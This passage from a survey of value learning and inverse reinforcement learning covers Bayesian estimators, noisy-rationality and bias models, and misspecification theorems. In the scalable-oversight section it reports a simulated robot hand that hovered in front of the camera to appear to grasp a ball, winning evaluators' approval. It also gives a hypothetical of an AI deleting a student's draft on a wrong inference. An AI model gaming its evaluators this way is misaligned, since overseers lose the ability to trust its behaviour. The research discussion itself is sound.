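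A commenter on the essay objects that a highly capable AI will understand what people mean by their words, and so will already have the right variables. Wentworth replies that the designers must still find those variables inside the AI, or refer to them in some other way, before they can make them its goal. The reply seems right, though it means the remaining difficulty may be more about locating human concepts than defining them.

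Abram Demski, whose earlier posts named the problem, answers the dilemma differently. He thinks the AI should learn the human's prior along with the human's utility function. Plans that rest on beliefs the human doesn't trust are bad from the human's point of view, even if they serve the right values. If the human does trust the AI's way of learning, an AI that starts from the human's prior will come to trust that way of learning too. Since human beliefs are full of errors, Demski means the prior that people would endorse on reflection. He would also have the AI learn how people want to revise their values when something they cared about turns out not to exist.

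This makes the estimation problem larger. A man who leaves food out for his grandfather's ghost may believe in the ghost and want it to be content, or he may not believe in it and value the custom. His behaviour is the same in both cases, but learning that there are no ghosts would give him a reason to stop only in the first.

### Is a utility function the right model?

Even when defined over the right domain, a utility function may be the wrong way to represent a person's values. The best-known objection is that people's choices violate the axioms under which a utility function exists, but Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, considers other problems more serious. A utility function treats preferences as a black box that turns circumstances into decisions, so it leaves out the internal processes where much of what matters about values happens.

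One of these problems is inner conflict. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it. In a test called "Less Is More", children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get only two, although they understand the rule. Fitting a model naively to their choices would suggest that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala also cites evidence that wanting and liking are separate processes in the brain, and that an intervention can suppress one without the other. He thinks what people both want and like should count for more than what they merely want, but behaviour alone may not distinguish the two. He adds that a black box does not explain how values change.

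His last objection concerns new situations. American law once held that landowners controlled all the air above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because landowners lost little and air travel became possible. Nobody could have reached that judgement from a record of the old preference without the reasons for it.

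Sotala proposes that values are concepts that carry a good or bad feeling because people have come to associate them with past rewards. An AI would map a person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, then use the map to rank outcomes. He admits that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires.

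There is still a good case for using a utility function as an approximation. Economists have built useful models from observed choices without knowing the reasons behind them, as Sotala acknowledges. An AI that acts under uncertainty also needs a way to weigh a likely small benefit against an unlikely large one, and Sotala's map of concepts would have to provide one too. The aeroplane example is mostly an objection to a poor choice of domain. A function defined over legal rules doesn't cover aeroplanes, but one defined over what owners get from their land, such as crops and quiet, could show that a plane at high altitude barely reduces those benefits.

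A model of human error might explain the children's choices as mistakes. The addict is harder to fit, even with a pool of utility functions. If the AI gives a probability of one half to "wants the drug" and one half to "wants to be free of it", it assumes that only one of them is true, but the addict has both desires at once.

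## From prior and behaviour to an estimate

Once the agent and the scope of the utility function are defined, we still need a rule for turning a record of behaviour into an estimate. Sezener offers a very general rule in a four-page conference paper built around a single equation. The paper has no experiments or worked examples, and is interesting mainly because it assumes so little about the person.

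### Sezener's framework

Sezener models a person as two programs for a universal computer, a reward program p_R and an agent program p_A. The environment can be any function. At each step, the environment outputs an observation, p_R reads it and outputs a reward, and p_A reads both and outputs an action, which the environment uses to produce the next observation. The reward is a number between a fixed minimum and maximum. In AIXI the environment computes the rewards, but Sezener uses a separate program for them because, he argues, a person's reward signals come from brain areas such as the striatum.

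The AI knows the person's actions and observations but neither program. Sezener gives a program p the prior weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and treats the two programs as independent, so the weights of a pair multiply. After the history, the weight of a reward program is

w(p_R) = Σ 2^(−(ℓ(p_R) + ℓ(p_A))),

where the sum runs over every agent program p_A that outputs exactly the recorded actions when it receives the recorded observations and the rewards that p_R computes from them. Dividing by the total for all reward programs turns these weights into probabilities.

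The shortest pair that fits the record has more weight than any other single pair, but the estimate doesn't always favour its reward program. Suppose only two reward programs fit. The first has 9 bits and fits with one agent program of 20 bits, so its weight is 2^(−29). The second has 10 bits and fits with three agent programs of 20 bits, so its weight is 3 · 2^(−30). The second has 1.5 times the weight of the first, even though the first is in the shortest pair.

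The person doesn't have to be rational, so p_A could be a program that procrastinates or misjudges odds. Sezener points out that assuming people behave optimally would ignore the research on cognitive biases, and would also rule out superintelligent machines, since nothing can choose better than an optimal agent. But p_A could also ignore its rewards and print the recorded actions, which would match the behaviour whatever the reward program is. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) argue that simplicity alone can't separate a person's planning from their rewards.

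The reward program reads only observations, so "left box" can be a candidate in the two-box example only if the person observes which box they opened, for instance by seeing their own hand.

Sezener acknowledges that his method assumes deterministic programs and a complete record, though he thinks a version with random programs and noisy records is possible. He also acknowledges assuming that the person can't inspect the reward mechanism and learns what is rewarding only by experiencing it. For someone who knows in advance what they will enjoy, p_A would need p_R itself as an extra input.

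He then suggests that researchers could infer the values of some "good" members of society, process them, and give a mixture to an AI as its reward mechanism. The processing would remove values that make sense only for a living body. For example, a robot should value providing people with food, but not eating. Sezener calls this processing an open problem. Choosing the good members of society is another, because it requires a judgement about values that can't be derived from the equation. He also uses "goals", "rewards", "utilities" and "values" interchangeably, which makes it easy to overlook how much he assumes in going from a signal in the striatum to a person's values.

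Dewey's value learner keeps adjusting its pool of utility functions while it acts. Sezener objects that Dewey doesn't specify how to make the adjustments, and he wants people to finish estimating and processing the values before an AI receives them. This is safer in one respect, since the AI can't influence the evidence, but it also prevents the AI from correcting a mistaken estimate later.

### What a computer could calculate

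No computer can calculate Sezener's weights exactly, because there are infinitely many agent programs to check, including some that run forever without producing the next action. The weights are lower semicomputable, since a computer could run more and more pairs in parallel and add the weight of each pair once it had reproduced the record. But the probabilities are ratios of these rising totals, so their estimates could fall as well as rise.

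Sezener suggests either approximating the equation or replacing description length with another measure of complexity, such as the speed prior. Solomonoff's prior takes account of a program's length but not its running time. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objects that it therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which conflicts with the ordinary idea of simplicity. Under his alternative, all the data that take more than n steps to compute, even by an optimal method, share a total probability of about 1/n. In a simple version of the idea, a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps gets the weight

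2^(−ℓ) / t,

so doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. A 100-bit program that runs for about a million steps has the same weight as a 120-bit program that runs for one.

Up to a constant factor, Solomonoff's prior gives every string at least as much probability as any computable prior does. The speed prior gives up this guarantee in return for being computable, but it may still take impractically long to compute. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) prove that their variant takes at most doubly exponential time, or roughly 2^(2^n) steps for a record of n symbols. For ten symbols, that is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. They also prove that polynomial time is not enough.

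Computability aside, the speed prior may suit models of people better than a simplicity prior, because it penalises long running times and people have limited time to think. A program that plays chess by searching every possible continuation has a short description but an enormous running time. A simplicity prior favours it as a model of a human player until the player's moves contradict it. The speed prior gives more weight to a somewhat longer program that uses rules of thumb, which is probably closer to how people choose.

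### The general estimator

Sezener's sum is a form of Bayes' rule in which the AI averages over everything it doesn't know about how the person plans. With a planner p that may act at random, and a utility function U in place of the reward program, it becomes

P(U | h) ∝ P(U) · Σ P(p) · P(actions in h | p, U),

where the sum runs over the planners and ∝ means "proportional to". This version is a reconstruction, since Sezener writes out only the deterministic case. Practical methods usually replace the sum with a single planner. If π_U is the policy of a person with utility function U, the estimate is then

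P(U | h) ∝ P(U) · π_U(a₁ | h₀) · π_U(a₂ | h₁) · … · π_U(aₙ | hₙ₋₁).

The probabilities of the observations are the same for every candidate, so they cancel. The environment still matters, because a person's actions depend on what they expect to happen next as well as on their values.

The simplest choice for π_U is a policy that always takes the best action, but then a single mistake can rule out the true U. If the person in the fixed version of the two-box example took the apple from the left box twice and then the biscuit from the right one, all three candidates would have probability zero.

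Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), avoid this with a rule that makes better actions more likely without making them certain. In a Markov decision process, let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward that the person can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing perfectly from then on. The probability of the action is

π_U(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, a′)),

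where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. This is the Boltzmann choice rule, which has the same form as a formula in statistical physics, and a person who follows it is called noisily rational. The number β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action approaches certainty.

In the two-box example, the preferred option is worth one point more than the other. The person picks it with probability 0.8 if e^β = 4, which makes β about 1.39. If the difference were two points, the probability would rise to 16/17, or about 0.94, so bigger mistakes are rarer. Only the product of β and the rewards affects behaviour, so a careful person with mild preferences can behave exactly like a careless person with strong ones.

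The rule predicts that the person will make mistakes, but Q assumes that they will choose perfectly in future. The rule also treats mistakes as random, although many human mistakes are systematic. Ramachandran and Amir further assume that the person is not exploring and that their policy never changes, the kinds of restriction Sezener wanted to remove.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) develops a related rule for real driving data, where the records are noisy and the drivers imperfect. The rule assigns probabilities to whole sequences of decisions instead of normalising at every step. If the outcomes of actions are certain, sequences with higher total reward are more likely, and those with equal totals are equally likely. Both rules give the same probabilities in the two-box example, because no choice affects which options are available later.

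### The fixed two-box example

In the fixed version, the person takes the apple from the left box three times. The three candidates have description lengths of 2, 2 and 3 bits, so a simplicity prior gives them weights of ¼, ¼ and ⅛, which normalise to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The person picks the preferred option with probability 0.8.

| Candidate | Prior | Probability of the three choices | Product | Posterior |
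|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1, "apple" | 0.4 | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.2048 | 0.66 |
| U2, "biscuit" | 0.4 | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 0.0032 | 0.01 |
| U3, "left box" | 0.2 | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.1024 | 0.33 |

The products add up to 0.3104, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Three choices are enough to make "biscuit" very unlikely, because someone who wanted biscuits would have had to slip three times in a row. After ten rounds of the same kind, the odds of "apple" against "biscuit" would exceed a million to one.

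The odds of "apple" against "left box" stay at two to one however many rounds the AI observes, because each round multiplies the weights of both candidates by 0.8. The posteriors approach ⅔ and ⅓. Taking the biscuit from the right box would be a mistake under both candidates, so the AI would multiply both weights by 0.2 and the odds would still not change. The two candidates make different predictions only when the apple is not in the left box, as happens when someone swaps the contents.

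The preference for "apple" over "left box" therefore comes entirely from the prior. If the computer's language instead encoded "left box" in two bits and "apple" in three, the same record would favour "left box" by two to one. Enough data will outweigh the prior only if the hypotheses make different predictions about the data.

### One function or the whole posterior

An AI could report only the most probable utility function, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Here it is "apple", and the report would leave out a one-in-three chance that the person cares about something else.

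This can lead to a worse decision. Suppose the AI can leave the boxes alone for another round or remove them and hand over an apple. If it leaves them alone, the person gets what they want with probability 0.8, whichever candidate is true. Handing over an apple scores 1 if "apple" is true and 0 otherwise. An AI that relies on the MAP estimate compares 1 with 0.8 and removes the boxes, whereas one that keeps the whole posterior compares 0.66 with 0.8 and leaves them.

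Ramachandran and Amir show that the best single estimate depends on how one measures error. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. They consider the MAP estimate less representative in inverse reinforcement learning because the posterior typically has several peaks. They also prove that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the MAP estimate for one particular prior, which favours rewards near zero.

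The mean reward function is provably enough for choosing a policy. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards in different states, so its average over the posterior is the same weighted sum of the mean rewards. The policy that is best for the mean reward function therefore has the highest expected value. This holds only if the AI learns nothing more about the rewards while it acts. A delivery drone that can check where its customer is doesn't meet this condition.

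### Approximating the posterior by sampling

With three candidates the AI can calculate the posterior directly, but a reward function over a thousand states is a list of a thousand numbers. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw samples from the posterior with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts with a random reward function on a grid and finds the best policy for it. At each step it picks a neighbouring point on the grid, checks whether the current policy is still the best one, and repairs it if not. The repair usually takes little work because the rewards have barely changed. The algorithm always moves to the new point if the posterior is higher there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the new point's posterior divided by the current point's. Over a long walk, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited points approximates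 the posterior mean. The algorithm uses only ratios of posteriors, so it doesn't have to calculate the total that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior and N states, the walk needs on the order of N² steps, provided the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They argue that this condition is not really a restriction because the rewards can be scaled up again afterwards. But under the Boltzmann rule, smaller rewards make choices more random unless β grows to compensate, and their bound grows exponentially with β. The guarantee is therefore weak for large problems when people choose reliably.

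Their experiments are more encouraging. They generated random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect expert. One was a learning program stopped shortly before it reached the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither followed the Boltzmann rule exactly, yet the Bayesian method recovered the rewards and policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm. But both experts were programs that pursued a reward function of the assumed form in a known environment, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on people whose values may not have that form.

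Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning also differs in its prior, which Ramachandran and Amir fit to the problem instead of relying on one universal measure of simplicity. If most states probably don't matter, they use a prior that concentrates rewards near zero. For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, they use a prior with peaks at both extremes. For an adventure game about finding treasure in a dungeon, they use a prior that links the rewards of similar states, because whether a door is locked makes no difference once the agent is picking up the treasure.

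De Font-Reaulx would extend this kind of structure to human values in general. He argues that values have a rational structure in which some generate others, so an AI can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. If an AI knows that a man is devoted to his grandchildren and that they live in his village, it can infer that he cares what happens to the village after his death. A prior over description lengths could capture such connections only indirectly, to the extent that they made the man's values as a whole shorter to describe. An AI with the connections built into its prior needs less evidence, but it will misjudge anyone whose values don't fit together in the assumed way.

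## How the human's mistakes are modelled

The Boltzmann rule, under which better actions are more likely, treats every mistake as a random slip. Random slips have little effect on the estimate when there is a long record of behaviour, because the person still picks the better option most often. But someone with a false belief or a persistent bias makes the same mistake every time, and an AI that expects random slips will take the mistake for a preference.

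In the two-box example, suppose the boxes are closed and someone has swapped their labels, so the box marked "biscuit" holds the apple. The AI knows what is inside, but the person doesn't, and opens the chosen boxes only after the third round. A biscuit-lover who trusts the labels will usually take the apple, and here does so all three times. To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out "left box" and give "apple" and "biscuit" equal prior probabilities. If the AI assumes that the person knows the contents and picks the preferred food with probability 0.8, these three choices have probability 0.512 under "apple" and 0.008 under "biscuit". The AI becomes 98% sure that the person prefers apples, and each further round of the same kind multiplies the odds for this wrong answer by four.

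An AI that allows for false beliefs does better. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the person trusts the labels and a 10% chance that they know about the swap. The probability of the record under "biscuit" is 0.9 · 0.512 + 0.1 · 0.008, or about 0.46, against about 0.06 under "apple", so the AI is 89% sure of "biscuit". But further rounds can never take it above 90%, because a biscuit-lover who trusts the labels behaves exactly like an apple-lover who knows about the swap. If the AI had started with a 10% chance that the person trusts the labels, it would have ended up 89% sure of "apple". It needs other evidence about the person's beliefs, which it could get by correcting the labels and seeing whether the person switches boxes. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) also discusses the difference between watching and intervening, in the context of the hidden biases of people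 who use AI systems.

### Building known errors into the planner

If researchers know which mistakes people tend to make, they can write those mistakes into the planner, the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for plans that people make and later abandon. Its example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats mistakes as random noise might predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

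The second kind of mistake comes from hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by d steps counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 100/31 ≈ 3.2 and 110/32 ≈ 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100. The usual discount factor γ can't produce this reversal, because it reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion for each extra day.

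Evans and colleagues write the expected utility of an action a in state s, seen from d steps earlier, as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1),

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the person expects to take there. The person chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using EU at d = 0. A "Naive" person expects their future self to weigh the options as they do now, and so picks a′ as if the delay were still d + 1. A "Sophisticated" person knows that their future self will be impatient too, and picks a′ with the delay reset to 0.

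In the main scenario, someone walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Naive Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, which leads past a donut shop, and gives in to temptation when she reaches the shop. Sophisticated Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids it. The AI has to infer the utility function, the beliefs, the impatience k, the noise level and the type of planner together. It concludes from Alice's walk that she is either very erratic or Naive. If she is Naive, she must prefer the cafe to the donut shop, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may instead have taken the detour because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

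One test has three episodes, in which the person goes to a donut shop twice and the cafe once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, because they took a detour to avoid temptation on their one visit there. Evans and colleagues showed the same episodes to 50 people, and 54% said the person preferred the cafe. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations of Alice's and Beth's walks after seeing earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that involved giving in to temptation and avoiding it.

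These results support the claim that people explain behaviour by systematic errors as well as preferences. They are weaker evidence that the inferences are correct. The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so an even split is consistent with it. The agreement with 0.59 may only mean that the people and the model were both unsure. Alice and Beth are also fictional, so there are no true preferences to check the inferences against. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

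When a person's errors are modelled correctly, their values can be easier to infer than a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away whatever the rewards are worth, whereas an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which reveals their preference. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) has a related result for people who choose between two options without knowing the facts. A doctor who is certain of a diagnosis does what any other doctor would do, but an unsure doctor's choice shows how she weighs a missed illness against needless treatment.

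In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) account for another source of error by estimating what a person pays attention to. A driver who passes very close to a cyclist may not care about the risk or may not have seen the cyclist, and the close pass reflects the driver's values only in the first case. They tested the method on driving scenarios recorded on real roads, but the drivers whose attention they inferred were trained programs.

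All these methods fail if the person's actual error is not among those they model. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student misjudged how long the work would take. An AI that knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

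### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data along with the rewards. Without further assumptions this is impossible, since a planner that ignores its reward function can reproduce any behaviour. They assume first that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This still doesn't distinguish someone who maximises a reward function from someone who minimises its negative, since the two behave identically. They therefore need a second assumption, and try two alternatives: that the AI knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal. Under the first alternative, the AI in the two-box example could pay the person to bring it an apple, see them bring a biscuit, and learn that they trust the labels.

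The planner is a neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning algorithm. It takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. If the rewards are known, the AI adjusts the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour. It can then hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards. If the rewards are unknown, the AI first trains the network to copy a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

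The tests used 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards. The twelve simulated people were an optimal planner, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, and short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident planners, each with and without random noise. Shah and colleagues measured what fraction of the maximum possible reward an AI would obtain by planning optimally with the rewards it had inferred.

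| Planner the AI uses | Average of all twelve | Optimal person | Optimal person with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network trained to be noisily rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learned, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learned, no rewards known | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Exact planning algorithm | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Both learned planners beat both fixed assumptions on average. But Shah and colleagues conclude that this gain is much smaller than the loss from using a network in place of an exact algorithm, citing the 98.1% in the last row. This seems too pessimistic. The exact algorithm did better than the planner learned from known rewards for all six people without noise, even the biased ones, but did worse for five of the six with noise. Real behaviour is noisy, so the comparison with noise probably matters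 more.

The assumption that the person is close to optimal was essential. Without initial training on an optimal planner, the AI learned everything together and obtained only 2.6% of the possible reward. Yet this version correctly predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions in new grids with the walls moved, compared with 64% for the version that had the initial training. Accurate prediction, even in new surroundings, is therefore poor evidence that an AI has learned someone's values.

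These tests used only simulated people, each with the same bias in every grid. Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, a person who trusts labels in a shop may not trust them in a psychology experiment.

### What an evaluator believes about the AI

People also make mistakes when they judge an AI's behaviour, and much of the evidence about human preferences now comes from such judgements. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies evaluators who don't fully understand what they are seeing. In one of its examples, designers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball, and the evaluators approved.

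Lang and Forré separate what happens from what the evaluator believes has happened. Let ξ be a trajectory and o what the evaluator observes of it. The evaluator cares about certain features f, such as "the hand holds the ball", and gives each of them a value v(f). The true worth of the trajectory is

G(ξ) = Σ n(f, ξ) · v(f),

where n(f, ξ) is the amount of feature f in the trajectory. In a Markov decision process, the features can be the steps from one state to the next, and n counts how often each step occurs, with later ones discounted. The evaluator's rating is

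G_O(o) = Σ m(f, o) · v(f),

where m(f, o) is the amount of f that the evaluator expects after seeing o. A human belief model consists of the features, the two rules n and m, and the set of value assignments v that the AI considers possible.

Suppose the AI knows this model and has enough feedback to work out every rating exactly. The main theorem describes the ambiguity that remains. The ratings determine the true worth of every trajectory if and only if any two possible assignments v that give the same ratings also agree on the worth of every trajectory.

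In the robot hand example, an evaluator who sees the hovering hand believes that it holds the ball, so the high rating is evidence about the value of holding the ball, not of hovering. If the AI considers every assignment of values to trajectories possible, hovering could have any value. If it assumes that all that matters is whether the hand holds the ball, it can learn the value of hovering from one rating of a plainly empty hand, because the two must have the same value. The false belief does no harm in this second case only because the AI has made a strong and correct assumption about what the evaluator cares about.

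Nobody has an exact model of an evaluator's beliefs, so Lang and Forré weaken the requirement. The AI can use a broader model if, for every possible assignment in the true model, the broader model contains one with the same ratings and the same worths, and if the broader model leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models trained on human data, which may already contain the features that people care about. This is only a proposal, and a broader model is more likely to include the truth but also more likely to leave ambiguity.

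### How wrong the human model can be

Every model of human error will be wrong to some extent, so it matters how much a wrong model distorts the estimate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) suppose that the AI has unlimited data but assumes the wrong rule for how the person chooses. The weaker of their two standards of success requires the inferred and true reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

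An AI that assumes perfect choice meets neither standard if the assumption is wrong in any way. An AI that assumes the Boltzmann rule meets the weaker one as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. It meets the stronger one only if it is wrong about nothing except β, the number that measures how reliably people choose well. Random noise is therefore a tolerable model of some mistakes and a bad model of others. A person who slips at random still takes the best action most often, but the biscuit-lover with the wrong labels and the smoker don't.

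None of the usual models can guarantee either standard if the AI has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about how actions affect the environment. Even a nearly correct discount factor may not give a nearly correct result, as Skalse and Abate proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), though they had presumed in 2022 that it would. They measure the difference between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all policies alike. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the usual models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which is very large on this scale.

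If an AI is slightly wrong about a person's discount factor, the error in the rewards it infers can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a person's reward function gives 900 points for entering a certain room and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, the later loss counts for 900 on entry, so the two cancel and the person neither seeks nor avoids the room. An AI that assumes a factor of 0.91 would expect these rewards to give a net loss of 10 points per visit. Because the person doesn't avoid the room, the AI infers a different reward function. The discrepancy grows in proportion to the rewards, so if they were a thousand times larger, it would be 10,000 points.

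*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it also proves a negative theorem. For any record of behaviour with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, there is a possible human who differs from the AI's model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. But this human is very artificial, because the construction changes the probabilities of exactly the actions in the record.

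Their positive theorem rules out such cases by assuming log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again. The expected squared error is then at most

(2/c) · D,

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds and D is the average divergence between the person's actual choices and the model's predictions. An AI with a better human model therefore has a smaller maximum error. The guarantee may still be weak in practice. Hong and colleagues also bound D for a person whose discount factor differs from the assumed one. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, their formula gives about 8.9. A divergence that large would mean that the person's actions were typically thousands of times more probable than the model predicted.

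In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the errors in the inferred reward were much smaller than the worst case. Simulated people on a grid underestimated the risk of slipping or gave too little weight to the future, and the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the human model. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people landing a simulated spacecraft, many of whom crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. The AI's estimate of where these people were trying to land improved as its model of them moved step by step from a near-perfect pilot to a program trained to copy them.

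Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and use a measure of error that can be small even when two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues' experiments also leave out the hard cases. In each one, the AI had to infer a single number, either the reward at a goal or the position of a landing pad. The candidates didn't include the room with its gains and losses of a thousand points. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, provided that the set contains the true one. That condition is reasonable for landing a spacecraft, but we can't assume it in a framework for general human values.

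Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to find the best policy for people who discount hyperbolically. So even an AI that models Alice's impatience perfectly could be unable to work out what would be best for her.

### Inferring values from other values

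Better models of error help an AI interpret the choices it sees, but they don't solve the value generalization problem. De Font-Reaulx knows nothing about the behaviour of Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and almost everyone values health. He proposes that an AI use connections like this to infer some values from others.

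His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake and the sum runs over the outcomes x that o affects. The impact on x is the expected value that the person attaches to x or its absence if o happens, minus the same quantity if o doesn't happen. Suppose that Miriam gives a winter without flu a value of 10 and a winter with flu a value of 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 40% to 10%. The vaccine is then worth 0.9 · 10 − 0.6 · 10 = 3 to her. If she believed that she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

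The formula overstates values in longer chains. Suppose Miriam cares about flu only because it would keep her from a wedding, which is worth 10 to her. Being free of flu then has a value of 10, but the formula also gives having flu a value of −10, which counts the same difference twice. As a result, the vaccine gets a value of 6 instead of 3, and each further link doubles the figure again. Setting the value of having flu to 0 corrects this without affecting the main argument.

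Reasoning backwards from the vaccine to the flu is harder. If an AI learns only that the vaccine is worth 3 to Miriam, it can't tell whether she values avoiding flu at 10 and expects the vaccine to cut her risk by 30 percentage points, or values it at 5 and expects a cut of 60 points. She may also have no fear of flu and want the vaccine because her employer requires it. The AI can only choose between these explanations if it knows what she believes, so it faces the problem of the wrong labels again. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone values smoking because they think it is harmless.

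He says utility functions hide these connections because they record that Miriam values the vaccine but not why. This is true of a bare ranking of outcomes, but inverse reinforcement learning already distinguishes the reward of a state from the value of reaching it, because its planners account for future rewards. If the model of the environment includes flu, "Miriam wants to avoid flu" is one of the reward functions that explain her visit to the clinic. The AI still needs a reason to prefer it to "Miriam enjoys injections", which could come from knowledge of what people usually want for its own sake.

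De Font-Reaulx argues for the method but offers no experiment. It should work for Sotala's landowners, provided that the AI knows why they value the air above their land. It should also work for most catastrophes, as de Font-Reaulx claims, because they destroy so many things that people are known to value. The method is much less useful when people value something for its own sake. However much the AI knew about a man's health, income and family, it could not infer that he wants Liverpool to win, and would have to learn that from his behaviour or by asking him.

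## Scoring how well behaviour serves a goal

A wrong model of human error can distort an estimate badly, and the right one is hard to find. Another approach is to look for a simple utility function that the person's behaviour serves unusually well. Someone who wins nearly every game of chess probably wants to win, because very few ways of moving the pieces would have done as well. We can conclude this without knowing how the player thinks or what mistakes they tend to make.

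### Goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, proposed a measure of this kind to find out whether behaviour alone can reveal that a policy has a goal. Being optimal for some utility function doesn't show that a policy π has a goal, because every policy meets that condition. For example, even if π consists of walking into the same wall for ever, it is optimal for a function that gives 1 to histories in which the person does exactly what π prescribes and 0 to all others. A dogmatic prior against leaving π also makes π optimal for almost any utility function.

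Kosoy's definition therefore charges for the complexity of both the goal and the beliefs. Let ζ be the beliefs about the environment that we attribute to the person, and let D(ζ) measure how far they depart from a universal simplicity prior. Let C(x) be the complexity of x in bits. The policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g, where g is positive, if there are some beliefs ζ and some utility function U such that

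C(π′) ≥ D(ζ) + C(U) + g

for every policy π′ whose expected utility, given ζ, is at least as high as that of π. In other words, any policy that does as well must be more complex than the goal and the beliefs together, by a margin of g bits. Suppose that it takes 1,000 bits to state the goal of winning at chess, that the beliefs add 500, and that the simplest policy as good as a certain grandmaster's takes 100,000. The grandmaster's g is then at least 98,500.

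The contrived utility function fails this test. π does as well as itself, so C(π) must also exceed the right-hand side by the margin. But a utility function that rewards only following π must contain a description of π, which makes C(U) about as large as C(π), so g cannot be positive. Beliefs under which departing from π leads to disaster must also describe π, so D(ζ) is large.

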